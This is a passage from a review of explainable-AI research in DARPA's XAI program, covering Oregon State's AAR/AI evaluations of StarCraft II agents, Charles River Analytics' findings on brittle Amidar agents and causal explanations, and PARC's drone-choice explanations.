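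These failures are a serious problem for the explanations, because no group improved over the 14 decisions. Participants predicted each attack before they saw its explanation, so an explanation could help only if they learned something from it that applied to later decisions. Some participants could describe the agent better at the end without being able to predict what it would do next. Scoring each prediction as right or wrong may also hide near misses. Panda, Das and colleagues (2024), who include two of the Oregon State researchers, later studied how to score such predictions, which is part of a wider problem that the program's psychology team worked on.

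### An agent whose plan is visible

Dodge and colleagues speculated that the agent itself was part of the problem. The 4-Towers agent is "model-free," meaning it learns how valuable an action is without learning what the action will lead to, so it makes no prediction of the next turn that anyone could inspect. The team thought it might be inherently difficult for people to form a coherent mental model of an AI that had no coherent model of its own.

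The paranoia gives this idea some support. The reward bars accurately showed the agent's estimates, but those included penalties for random attacks that no longer happened, so a person who trusted the bars could be misled about the game. Still, the 4-Towers study offers simpler reasons for bad predictions, such as too much information and attacks that went against common sense. The researchers also had no second type of agent for comparison.

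They therefore built a "model-based" agent, which predicts what will happen, and a new game for it to play. Tug-of-War runs on the commercial game StarCraft II. Two AI players face each other along a top lane and a bottom lane, and each has a base at its end of each lane. In every round they spend their income on buildings that produce soldiers, or on pylons that increase the income. Of the three kinds of soldier, marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A player wins by destroying an enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

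The agent chooses its purchases with a search tree, much as a chess program does:

1. A ranking network scores every purchase the agent can afford and keeps the best 20.
2. The same network keeps the opponent's ten best replies.
3. A transition network predicts the state of the game after each combination of purchase and reply.
4. The agent repeats the process from the predicted states, with fewer options, so that it looks two rounds ahead.
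5. An evaluation network estimates the chance of winning from each state at the end of the tree.
6. The agent works backward, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that hurts it most.

Suppose one purchase leads to a 90% or a 40% chance of winning, depending on the opponent's reply, and another leads to 70% or 60%. The agent picks the second purchase because its worst case is 60%. The tree contains all of this, so it can serve as the explanation. A person who knows the game can check whether a predicted state is possible.

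Dodge and colleagues call the full tree a sound and complete explanation of the decision, but it is complete only in the sense that anyone can follow how the winning chances pass back through it. The chances themselves come from a neural network, and the tree doesn't explain how the network calculates them. "Where does the % come from?" one participant asked. The full tree is also far too big for a screen, so participants saw only a few branches that the researchers had selected.

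### The 22-person comparison

In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) divided 22 students into two groups of 11. One group could open the tree and examine the agent's predictions. The other saw only the possible purchases and a value for each, as if the agent were model-free. Everyone watched seven decisions and answered written questions about them. The researchers then counted the statements about the agent's reasoning that clearly drew on the explanation.

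| Type of statement | With the tree | Without the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 23 | 7 |
| Inferences | 16 | 9 |
| Reports of a flaw or of confusion | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 20 |

Ten of the 11 people with the tree made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 without it. In their flaw reports, people without the tree only disagreed with the agent's strategy, asking for example why it hadn't spent all its money, while some people with the tree caught wrong predictions, such as a number of marines that never appeared.

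The result is useful to designers, but it doesn't test the idea behind the study. Both groups watched the same model-based agent, and the researchers hid most of the tree from one group. This kept the agent's decisions identical, which is good practice, but the study therefore compared a longer explanation with a shorter one. People who see more predictions have more to comment on. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were too small for meaningful statistics and that the study provides little evidence about whether people's mental models were accurate.

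### The seven steps of AAR/AI

After watching people struggle with the explanations, the team concluded that participants had to invent a method for understanding the agent while also trying to understand it. The researchers borrowed the After-Action Review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A leader asks what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to do better. Hospitals and fire crews have adopted versions of it, and a review of 61 studies found a moderate benefit on average.

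Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted a medical version of the procedure for judging an AI agent and called it After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI. A facilitator runs the session and an assessor judges the agent:

1. The facilitator defines the domain and the rules of the evaluation.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, usually by asking the assessor for a prediction.
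4. The assessor identifies what actually happened.
5. The assessor describes why it happened, with the help of the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor writes down what to learn from this decision, such as what the agent should have done differently.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from all of them together.

In the adapted review, only the assessor learns. Soldiers in an Army review discuss their own performance so that they can improve, but an AI agent doesn't take part in the discussion and is no better afterward.

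In the team's later test of the procedure, the game pauses at round 8. The assessor predicts which lane the agent will build in and what it will buy, then watches the round and writes down what the agent did, why it probably did so, and what it should have done. The tree appears only after this. The assessor picks a row of predictions and checks it from left to right. One box shows two enemy immortals in the bottom lane, which is impossible because the enemy has only one building that produces immortals and a building produces one soldier per round. The assessor clicks on the box, perhaps labels the problem "counting," and explains what is wrong and what the box should show instead. The assessor must finish this row before starting another.

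Mai and colleagues first tried the procedure on 11 students, with paper drawings of the tree and index cards for the answers. Several said it kept their thinking organized, though one complained that "some of this stuff kind of repeats." Some students read too much into the tree and were sure the agent was following a long-term plan to destroy a particular base, although it looked only two rounds ahead.

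The review presents AAR/AI as a response to the 22-person comparison. The full report shows that those 22 people were already answering AAR/AI questions, because the team had tried the procedure on the 11 students beforehand. The order doesn't affect the results, but the discrepancy shows how a retrospective can make overlapping work look like a neat series of discoveries.

### The controlled test

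*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) compared people who used the procedure with people who didn't. The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and had never taken a class in AI. A coin toss put 33 in the AAR/AI group and 32 in the other. After a 30-to-40-minute tutorial, everyone watched the same agent lose the same game and looked for problems in the same trees at two decisions. Each decision contained five known flaws, such as a damaged base healing, which the rules don't allow.

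| Average per participant | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Recall is the share of the known flaws that a person found, and precision is the share of the person's reports that were correct. The researchers gave up to two points for each flaw, one for marking the right place and one for describing the flaw properly, with half a point for a partial description. With ten flaws there were 20 points to earn, so

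recall = points ÷ 20

precision = points ÷ (2 × number of reports)

An invented participant, Ana, submits 12 reports. She marks and fully describes the impossible immortal (2 points), marks the healing base but describes it only partly (1.5), and marks a third flaw but misunderstands it (1). Two more reports repeat the first flaw and earn nothing extra. The other seven concern things that aren't on the list. Ana has 4.5 points, so her recall is 4.5 ÷ 20 = 22.5% and her precision is 4.5 ÷ 24 = 18.75%. She is close to the average of the AAR/AI group.

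The difference in recall is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The difference in precision is barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.046). In the review, Dodge and colleagues put the finding under the heading "High recall in finding 'bugs,'" and show the values only in a chart. A recall of 23% is much better than 8%, but it isn't high, since the average person with AAR/AI still missed more than three-quarters of the bugs. Khanna and colleagues attribute this partly to the two-hour limit on the sessions.

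They also write that people with AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of one group and 40% of another find a flaw, the odds are 1 to 9 and 2 to 3. The odds are six times as high in the second group, but people in it are only four times as likely to find the flaw. Recall was about three times as high in the AAR/AI group.

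The review describes the flaws as naturally occurring. All ten did originate in the agent's networks, but Khanna and colleagues exaggerated nine of them because people in early trials rarely noticed the originals. Both groups saw the exaggerated versions, so the comparison is fair, but the recall figures are probably higher than assessors would achieve on the agent's unaltered mistakes.

Precision, by contrast, may be understated, because the researchers told participants that anything they thought was a problem counted as one, but gave credit only for the ten flaws on the list. Some of Ana's seven uncredited reports might be sensible criticisms of the agent's strategy. The listed flaws were objective errors, mostly violations of the game's rules, and the team had found them by writing scripts. An engineer could do the same without recruiting participants. People are most useful for finding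 strategic mistakes that no script can define, and the study didn't score those.

### Credit for the explanations or the procedure?

Both groups saw the same explanations, so the explanations can't account for the difference between them. Fern made the same point when he told the university that good tools are "only part of the story." The experiment also doesn't show how much the trees helped, because every participant had one. The task was to find errors inside the tree, so no group could have done it without one. The researchers could instead have asked people to say when the agent was likely to lose, which can be done with or without a tree.

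*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) comes closer to measuring the value of an explanation. People in the study tried to tell a normal game-playing agent from a flawed one, and 57% succeeded without any explanation. The researchers then showed them how the screen would have had to look for the agent to act differently. The success rate rose to 90%, according to Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, and 60% could name the specific flaw.

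The benefit in the AAR/AI test came from the procedure, but the procedure has several parts. The AAR/AI group answered more questions about each round and each problem, and could label the problems they found. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, while the other group could move around the tree freely. They also spent significantly more time on both decisions. Any of these differences could have produced much of the benefit, and a simple instruction to check every row might work nearly as well as the full procedure.

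Both groups made the same predictions about the agent's action, so this popular part of the procedure can't explain why one group found more flaws. Predicting may still keep people active and help them learn, as Dodge and colleagues suggest.

Some of the gain came from people submitting more reports. By the formulas above, a person's recall equals precision times the number of reports, divided by ten. If the people without AAR/AI had submitted 13.2 reports each at their own precision of 11.6%, their recall would have been about 15%, roughly halfway from 8% to 23%. The other half of the gain came from better reports. Khanna and colleagues are right that AAR/AI did more than encourage people to complain about everything, but getting them to write more was a large part of its effect.

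The team originally wanted to help people decide when to rely on the agent, and finding flaws doesn't fully achieve that. A person who finds four errors in a tree may still not know whether they are serious enough to justify taking over from the agent. The first version of AAR/AI asked assessors whether they would let the AI make decisions for them, but the team dropped that question from the 22-person study and didn't measure this willingness in the controlled test either.

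### Explanation as a form of teaching

Dodge and colleagues conclude that using an AI's explanations is a learning activity, and that researchers should design explanations as educational experiences. Margaret Burnett, who worked with Fern on the project, told Oregon State University that explainable AI "is not something you produce or consume." On this view, a designer should first decide what people need to learn, then choose an explanation, exercises and a test that fit that goal.

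The controlled test supports the practical half of this argument. The same tree helped people far more when they had a method for working through it. Researchers who find that an explanation doesn't help people may be blaming the explanation when people only lacked a method for using it.

But the team has little evidence that anyone learned much about the agent. One way to measure learning is to give people new problems without the tree in front of them. Khanna and colleagues counted the flaws people reported while they could see the tree, and gave no test afterward. The closest thing to such a test in the whole series was the 4-Towers prediction task, on which nobody improved.

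The review also cites Bloom's taxonomy, a scale that educators use to grade understanding from recalling facts (level 1) to creating new ideas (level 6). All 11 students in the first AAR/AI study reached level 5 at least once, and ten reached level 6. The researchers assigned these levels based on the students' remarks. They rated one student's forecast that the enemy would buy banelings and the agent would buy marines as level 6, though most viewers of the game could have made the same forecast. The study had no comparison group, and a remark could be rated at a high level even if it was wrong.

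The educational view also creates a risk that researchers will choose their goal after seeing the results. Dodge and colleagues suggest that a written account may be a better measure than predictions if the goal is for people to interpret an AI. That is reasonable if researchers set the goal in advance. In the 4-Towers study, the researchers had planned both measures, and the explanations did well on one and badly on the other, so choosing the goal afterward would have determined whether they were judged a success.

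Participants took a tutorial of about 40 minutes, then spent up to 40 minutes on each decision. DARPA's intelligence analyst, with a long queue of alerts, could not spend that long on each one, but its vehicle operator might well find an hour or two worthwhile.

### Later uses

Fern told the university that DARPA was impressed by the controlled test and extended the team's funding for a year. The team had therefore already benefited from the result when it wrote about it. At the end of 2021, Fern and Burnett were looking for partners to validate the approach further.

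The later work mostly extends AAR/AI. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues) added charts so that assessors could handle more complex games. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) adapted the procedure to whole games instead of single decisions. Ten people used it to rank six versions of an agent that played a generalized form of tic-tac-toe. Their rankings were good overall, but they had trouble with agents of similar strength. All ten used AAR/AI, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without it.

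Another group has borrowed the idea for people who work alongside an AI. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) presents software that replays a Minecraft session and lets the human player question a language model about what the AI teammate did. The paper provides a tool and a setting for experiments, but it doesn't compare people who had the review with people who didn't. Nobody outside Oregon State appears to have repeated the controlled test.

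Rachum and colleagues propose a stricter standard. They would deliberately break agents, give an AI coding assistant one explanation method at a time, and measure how well each agent performs after the attempted repair. In AAR/AI, people suggested changes to the agent, but nobody made the changes to see whether it played better. The proposal also includes a coding assistant that gets no explanation, a comparison the Oregon State test lacked. They have not yet run the experiment. They expect the assistant without explanations to be hard to beat, partly because in an earlier benchmark, where a language model tried to predict another model's behavior, no explanation method did better than having no explanation.

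## Charles River Analytics: brittle agents and wrong mental models

An explanation can't describe an agent's strategy if the agent doesn't have one. A team led by Charles River Analytics, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran into this problem in the XAI program. Its project, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), also included researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Brown University and the company Roth Cognitive Engineering, and had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million.

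Druce and colleagues reviewed the project in an arXiv report and drew four lessons from it. The report's title lists brittle AI, causal confusion and bad mental models before any successes.

### A new explanation for each task

The first lesson is that explanations have to be highly tailored to their scenario. Turek told the National Academies that different people need different explanations. The CAMEL team found that the task matters too. It had built explanations for a network that finds pedestrians in photographs, agents that play the arcade game Amidar, and agents that help a person play StarCraft II.

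A useful explanation of an answer about a photograph names the thing in the picture that led to the answer, such as a head. *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations of the pedestrian network on 22 people. The explanations made people trust and accept the system more, but didn't help them predict its answers.

A StarCraft player needs something else, and the team's first scenario for that game failed. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page from the program's software toolkit, describes a scenario with a clearer purpose. A squad of marines defends a central base, and the player can either command the squad or let the AI do it. After each episode, the player reads explanations of what the AI did, which can help them decide when to let it take command.

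Tailoring the explanations takes work for every new task, because someone has to choose the concepts they will mention and design a way to present them. XAITK lists only the team's own StarCraft II map as a place to apply the software. Anyone who wanted CAMEL to explain a drone's behavior would probably have to repeat much of this work.

### How one filled line breaks an agent

The second lesson is that many high-scoring agents are extremely brittle, meaning they fail when their surroundings change slightly. The clearest evidence comes from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves around a grid of 88 line segments and earns a reward the first time it crosses each one. Five enemies share the grid, and touching one ends the episode. The enemies follow the same timetable in every game, and the player always starts in the same place.

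In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues trained deep Q-networks to play Amidar. Like Oregon State's 4-Towers agent, these networks pick the move with the highest estimated future reward. They base their estimates on the last four screen frames. The researchers wrote their own version of the game so that they could change one feature at a time.

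In one example, they filled in a single segment before the agent began. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been. The researchers also tried adding a segment, filling up to four segments, removing enemies, shifting one enemy along its path and moving the player's starting point. Filled segments and new starting points hurt the agent's performance most. The agent mostly stood still, and often died without crossing any segments.

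To check whether the changed games were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each changed version and compared its reward with the original agent's reward on the original board. The new agents earned 77% as much with filled segments and 90% as much with random starting points, so a network could learn to play those versions well. The version with missing enemies is less clear, because even the agent trained on it earned only 14% as much.

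Ordinary tests miss this weakness because they put the agent back in the game it trained on. Witty and colleagues call good performance there "repetition." They use "interpolation" for good performance in situations that the agent could reach but normally doesn't, for example after a human has played the first part of the game. "Extrapolation" means doing well in situations that no sequence of moves could produce, such as a board with one segment already filled at the start. They measured how well the agent judged its own prospects in each case:

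value estimate error = v̂(s) − v(s)

Here, v̂(s) is the reward the network predicts from situation s, and v(s) is the reward it then collects. If it predicted 60 and collected 5, for example, the error would be 55. On the original board, the errors were small and fell on both sides of zero. In the unfamiliar situations, the network always overestimated. An interface that displayed these estimates as a sign of confidence would therefore have reassured users just when the agent was about to fail.

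More training of the same kind slightly worsened the problem, but more varied training helped. When the researchers made an agent begin each training game with 50 random moves, its reward on the changed boards nearly doubled. Brittleness is therefore partly a result of narrow training, and these results may not apply to every agent. Still, the problem went well beyond one game. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes poor performance on "even slightly adjusted" environments to the common practice of training and testing agents in the same one. Druce and colleagues also tested agents trained with two other methods, PPO and MuZero, and still listed brittleness among their main lessons.

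The managers' issue of *Applied AI Letters* included this research, published as *Measuring and characterizing generalization in deep reinforcement learning* (2021), but not the team's review.

### When there is no strategy to explain

Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) concluded in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the Amidar agent was using enemies as a signal for what to do next. To people who watched it, the agent seemed to be hiding, because it would wait in a safe position until the enemies had passed, or dodge to a nearby level. But it did worse on average when the researchers removed an enemy, and worse still when they removed more. An agent that was avoiding enemies should have found the game easier with fewer of them.

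In the review, Druce and colleagues compare such an agent to an actor in a play. An actor can leave the stage at the right moment because another actor has spoken the cue, while the audience may believe that the character is fleeing danger. If the other actor forgets the line, the first may stay where he is.

The explanation "The agent waited because an enemy was close" may sound sensible and fit everything the viewer has seen, but it is false if the agent has only learned a routine. It is also harmful, because it leads the viewer to expect that the agent will avoid enemies on a different board. A better interface or a more careful reader can't fix this, because the problem is in the agent. Oregon State's remedy, an agent that plans with a model, at least gives the explanation a plan to describe.

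Akanksha Atrey and David Jensen, who had both worked on the generalization study, tested some of these plausible explanations with Kaleigh Clary in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). They started with saliency maps of an Amidar agent trained by another method. Enemies near the player seemed to light up more than distant ones, as if the agent were watching for danger. But when they measured the distances over 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. They then moved enemies closer to the player and farther away, which had almost no effect on the maps.

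The maps also highlighted the score displayed on the screen. When the researchers altered that number during play, for example by resetting it to zero every few moments, the agent earned less, typically because it died early. A person playing Amidar could ignore a faulty scoreboard, but this agent had apparently come to rely on the number as part of its routine. The highlighting stayed much the same whether the agent played well or badly, so nobody could have worked out from the maps how the number affected the agent's play.

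Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the game. Their enemy experiment shows that the maps gave no good reason to believe the story about danger. It doesn't prove that the agent ignored its enemies, since the maps may have failed to show what the agent used.

Some true statements about a brittle agent are still useful, such as a warning that it is in unfamiliar territory. Druce, Harradon and Tittle built an interface for Amidar around such warnings. It plotted the agent's value estimate error against the distance between the current situation and the most similar one from training:

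distance = min ‖F(s*) − F(s)‖²

F(s) is the list of numbers that the network computes from situation s just before its final layer. The formula takes the smallest squared difference between F(s) and F(s*) over all stored training situations s*. The researchers measured distance in these numbers because two screens that look almost identical to a person can produce very different numbers, or the reverse.

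The interface also showed how well the agent would do if someone added a line segment, filled one in or moved the player. A green border meant the agent would earn more than 75% of its usual reward, and a red border meant it would earn less. But the software couldn't have produced the graph live, because it had to play each game to its end to calculate the value estimate error.

### Answering "why" and "what if"

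The third lesson is that causal models allow rich explanations, but it isn't always clear how to present them. A causal model describes how changing one thing would change another. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018) gives the team's argument for using one, which is that anyone who asks for an explanation of a network's decision wants to know what would have to be different for the decision to change.

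Take the statement that a network detected a pedestrian because it saw a head. It implies that without the head, the network would have been less likely to detect a pedestrian. Harradon and colleagues define the effect of such a change as

effect = P(outcome | do(change), evidence) − P(outcome | evidence)

The word "do" means that someone makes the change instead of waiting to observe it. Heads and shoulders usually appear together in photographs, so comparing photographs with and without heads can't show which of the two the network uses. Removing only the head separates their effects. If, for example, the network gave a pedestrian a probability of 0.9 with the head and 0.3 without it, removing the head would have an effect of −0.6.

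The model also needs concepts that people understand. A user would learn nothing from being told that a particular artificial neuron caused the detection, even if that were correct. Harradon and colleagues therefore trained additional networks to compress the activity inside the pedestrian detector into a few simpler images, while preserving the information the detector needed for its answer. They then changed these images and recorded what happened to the output.

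For StarCraft II, the team chose the concepts itself. One example XAITK gives is "number of enemies in the top half of the screen", which software can calculate from a map of enemy positions. The team recorded these quantities and the agent's actions over several hundred episodes, then fitted a model to predict the actions from the quantities. To explain an action, the software searches for changes to the quantities that would make the model predict a different one.

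Suppose a player asks, "Why did the agent attack?" In *CAMEL*, Charles River Analytics' page about the project, the answer is that the agent would have retreated if one enemy, enemy-294, had been 50% healthier. If that enemy had 40 points of health, the software might have tried 45, 50 and 55, and the model still predicted an attack. At 60, which is 50% more than 40, the model predicted a retreat. The answer identifies the enemy's weakness as a reason for the attack.

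A player can ask a "what if" question to find out what the agent would do if a condition changed, for example if a third enemy joined two already in the top half of the screen. The software sets the number of enemies there to three, leaves the other conditions as they were and reads off the predicted action. In XAITK's example, the agent would move to location A3 if the number were greater than two.

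XAITK reports that the model was over 99% accurate on data kept out of its training. That figure measures how well the model predicts what the agent did in recorded play, but a "what if" answer is about a situation that didn't occur. If weak enemies always appeared when the agent had many marines, the recordings alone couldn't show which of the two made it attack. A brittle agent may also act quite differently in the changed situation than its past behavior suggests. The surest check is to make the change in the game and watch what the agent does, as Atrey and colleagues did in Amidar.

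Even when all the answers are correct, there may be far too many of them. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with a gardener who doesn't water the flowers, which then die. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but people blame only the gardener, because watering them was the gardener's job. The mathematics of the causal model doesn't include that expectation.

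A StarCraft agent might have retreated if one enemy had been healthier, if another had been closer or if the agent had lost two marines. The software has to rank these answers, and the smallest change isn't necessarily the most useful to mention. A player may learn more from "the agent retreats when outnumbered" than from the exact health of enemy-294.

Some outside evidence indicates that causal explanations are worth this trouble. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) describes a study in which 120 people watched agents play StarCraft II and received explanations of the agents' actions. Explanations from a causal model worked better than two other kinds on measures including how well people could predict the agents' behavior.

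### Stories that people keep

According to the fourth lesson, people "conjure fantastically wrong mental models for AIs", and these are often hard to break. The Amidar interface was an attempt to break one. Druce, Harradon and Tittle showed 18 people 12 video sequences of three agents playing, some with the interface and some with only the game and a simpler display. Afterward, participants completed questionnaires, looked at 36 frozen game screens and predicted how the agents would perform.

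| | With explanations | Without explanations | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.32 | 2.60 | 0.058 |
| Acceptance, from 1 to 5 | 4.02 | 2.67 | 0.03 |

The paper's abstract reports that both trust and acceptance rose significantly, but the paper's result for trust narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The reported figure fits a test that counts only differences in the expected direction. A test that allowed for either direction would give about 0.12. The acceptance questions asked whether the interface helped people understand how the player would perform in different conditions, so people who had seen little more than the game had an obvious reason to give lower marks.

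It also isn't clear that trust should have risen. The interface was meant to reveal that the agents might fail after small changes, and one of the trust questions asked whether people felt the agent performed well. Someone who understood the warnings might reasonably have answered no. The predictions are a better test, but the group with explanations did only slightly better on them, even though it had about 15 minutes of training and the other group had less than five. Druce, Harradon and Tittle acknowledge that users may not have learned a significantly better mental model.

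This matches the pedestrian study, in which trust rose but predictions didn't improve. The two studies support the claim that wrong mental models persist despite explanations, but with only 40 participants in total, they could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Neither followed people over weeks of use, so they can't show how long a wrong idea would last.

Experts also make up stories about agents. In a survey of published research, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. In 40 of them, researchers proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior rather than only saying where it was "looking". Only three of the 46 came with further or more direct experimental evidence. One popular story is that agents playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it.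 When Atrey and colleagues moved the wall sideways, with its tunnel intact, the highlighting around the tunnel changed markedly, so it wasn't a reliable sign that the agent recognized tunnels.

The team's final StarCraft II study had better results. Druce and colleagues "poisoned" the agents by planting weaknesses for players to discover. According to Charles River Analytics, participants formed a more accurate mental model of the agent and achieved higher scores. They also followed its recommendations where it performed well but not where it performed poorly, which is very close to DARPA's definition of appropriate trust.

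Planting the weaknesses was sensible, because the researchers knew in advance when a player ought to overrule the agent. But it also avoided much of the difficulty the team had found in Amidar. A planted weakness can follow a one-sentence rule, such as failing whenever enemies come from one side. The Amidar agent broke down when someone filled in a line, which no simple rule about enemies or tactics would have predicted. The study is therefore good evidence that explanations can help people discover a fault that can be put into words, but much weaker evidence that they can help with the brittleness in the team's second lesson.

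### The company's version

Charles River Analytics makes stronger claims on its public page than appear in the review. The company says that the evaluation "supported all major hypotheses" and that CAMEL provides "accurate, understandable explanations of AI system decisions". It doesn't mention that the team had planted the agents' failures, and it gives no scores or number of participants. It also reports that trust increased in the pedestrian study but omits that people's predictions did not improve.

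Both accounts say that people invent wrong explanations for what an AI does. On its page, the company presents these "folk theories" as a danger that makes CAMEL necessary, while the review describes them as an obstacle that CAMEL's designers struggled to overcome. The company also admits that an AI can perform well on average and still make "inexplicable errors", but the review goes further and warns that many agents aren't suited to explanation at all.

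The company's CAMEL page promotes the work, but it also cites the less flattering review by name. Druce's comments are more careful than the rest of the publicity. In *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, a Charles River Analytics news item about the project, he says that the explanations are "not a 'one-off' exposure to the system" and that commanders could use them while training with complex AIs. That fits the finding that wrong mental models are hard to break. *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (Moody, Druce and Niehaus, 2022) presents a playable version of the StarCraft II system and likewise includes training for the user's mental model.

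The biggest gap is between the studies and the use the company imagines. Both the project page and the news item open with the leader of a small military unit who must decide whether to rely on an unmanned ground vehicle while defending a position. The news item predicts that CAMEL will "significantly affect" how organizations inside and outside the Department of Defense use machine learning. The experiments used photographs of pedestrians and two computer games, and in the most successful experiment the team itself had chosen the agents' faults.

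## PARC: choosing between two drones

The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a research company owned by Xerox, tested its explanations on a task closer to one the military might have. In its system, COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation), simulated drones carry supplies over mountains to units in the field. The user decides which of two AI-controlled drones is better for each mission. Both drones have weaknesses, and which one is better can change from map to map.

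Mark Stefik led the project. According to the *Gallery of Past Projects* on his website, PARC's partners were Carnegie Mellon University, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, West Point, and the universities of Edinburgh and Michigan. When the project began, Stefik told Printed Electronics Now (2017) that it was time to build a science of how AI systems learn and explain themselves, and perhaps even of their "ethical judgment". The team eventually put a much narrower question to users, which was whether people who read the explanations could tell which drone would do better.

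The "common ground" in the name is a shared vocabulary. Reinforcement learning doesn't give a drone words for its actions, so the team combined terms that people understand with terms the software can process, as *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes. In *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture* (2021), team members Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues go further and argue for modeling both the user and the learning algorithm with software that imitates human thinking. Comparing the two models would show where the user and the algorithm decide differently, and so what needs explaining.

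### One mission, explained

As an invented example, suppose a unit is waiting in a small clearing behind a ridge, surrounded by trees. Drone A flies high over everything and releases its package from that height. Drone B flies low, tries to go around high ground, and descends further before releasing its package. A user who sees only the two routes on a map may well prefer A because it stays clear of the mountains.

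COGLE's "what" explanation is a short text comparing what the two drones do. Here it might describe how A crosses the ridge and releases the package from 400 feet, while B flies through a pass in the ridge and releases it from 50 feet.

The "why" explanation gives the reason in terms of each drone's competencies, meaning what it has learned to do well. Stefik and colleagues established these by experimenting with counterfactuals, which are versions of a situation with something changed. In the invented mission, they could remove the trees and fly A again. If the package now reached the unit, they would know that the trees had been the problem, and they could explain that A hasn't learned to descend before releasing a package near trees. Their evidence would be what the drone did when the circumstances changed, which is the same kind of evidence that Charles River's researchers collected in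 Amidar.

The "where" explanation highlights risks on the map, such as the trees at the edge of the clearing, which the user may have overlooked. With all this information, most people would probably choose B.

### What people learned from the explanations

In the user study, however, participants saw each explanation only after they had chosen a drone, so it could help only with later decisions, as in Oregon State's 4-Towers study. This was a model induction study, in which people try to work out from examples how a system behaves. Participants had to learn each drone's strengths and weaknesses well enough to pick the better one by themselves on new terrain.

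The explanations had only a small effect on this ability. If "small" has its conventional meaning in psychology, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, the average person who saw explanations would do better than about 58% of people who didn't. In the preprint of their paper, Stefik and colleagues add that participants didn't learn to judge the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did. That is a demanding standard, but users who don't meet it are in a poor position to choose between the drones.

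DARPA's assignment included explaining behavior after the fact. Slides it presented in November 2017 describe an autonomous system that flies simulated missions and explains its behavior in an after-action review. In DARPA's call for proposals, the operator would then decide which missions to give the vehicle next. PARC's study was therefore a fair test, and the explanations did poorly on it.

Turek told the National Academies that explanations help only if a task is hard enough. Choosing a drone was hard, so the result suggests that a task can also be too hard for people to learn much from explanations.

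### Why the missions are hard to learn from

Stefik and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the combinatorial nature of the task. The risks of a mission vary with the terrain, the drone's decisions in flight and the goals of the mission, and the effect of one factor can depend on the others. The invented mission has four versions if only the pass and the trees can change:

| Pass through the ridge | Trees around the clearing | Better drone |
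|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | B, because A drops its package into the trees |
| yes | no | A, because it flies the shorter route |
| no | yes | neither, because A loses the package and B can't cross |
| no | no | A, because B can't cross |

Someone who starts with the version in the top row might infer one of two rules that fail elsewhere in the table: that B is better in the mountains, or that it is better wherever there is a pass. When neither drone can deliver the package, the choice may depend on the mission's goal, for example whether losing the drone would be worse than losing the package.

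A mission with ten factors that can each be present or absent has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, and a participant who practiced on 30 missions would see at most 3% of them. If the factors' effects simply added up, a user might need to learn only ten facts. But when the factors interact, an accurate explanation of one mission may give the user little help with the next. Software can practice on far more simulated missions than any person has time for, which helps explain why the AI pilots judged the missions better.

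This is a plausible account of why people learned little, but others fit the result too. People may have skimmed the explanations, needed more practice, or lacked a method for using them. Oregon State's team concluded that its own participants had lacked such a method before it developed AAR/AI.

People can sometimes learn to predict an autonomous vehicle. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes an online study in which people watched recordings from a car's front camera with explanations laid over the video. Both experts and non-experts formed better mental models and predicted the car's behavior better. It may have helped that they could connect each explanation with what the car was doing at that moment, though the driving scenes may also have involved fewer interacting factors than a drone mission.

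### Explaining before the decision

Stefik and colleagues came to think that explanations would be more useful if given before a decision that a person and an AI make together. The system would recommend a drone for the mission at hand and explain why, and the user would accept the recommendation or overrule it. The user would only need to check whether the reasons hold on this map, for instance by looking at the highlighted trees, and wouldn't need to remember earlier missions or find a rule that covers all of them.

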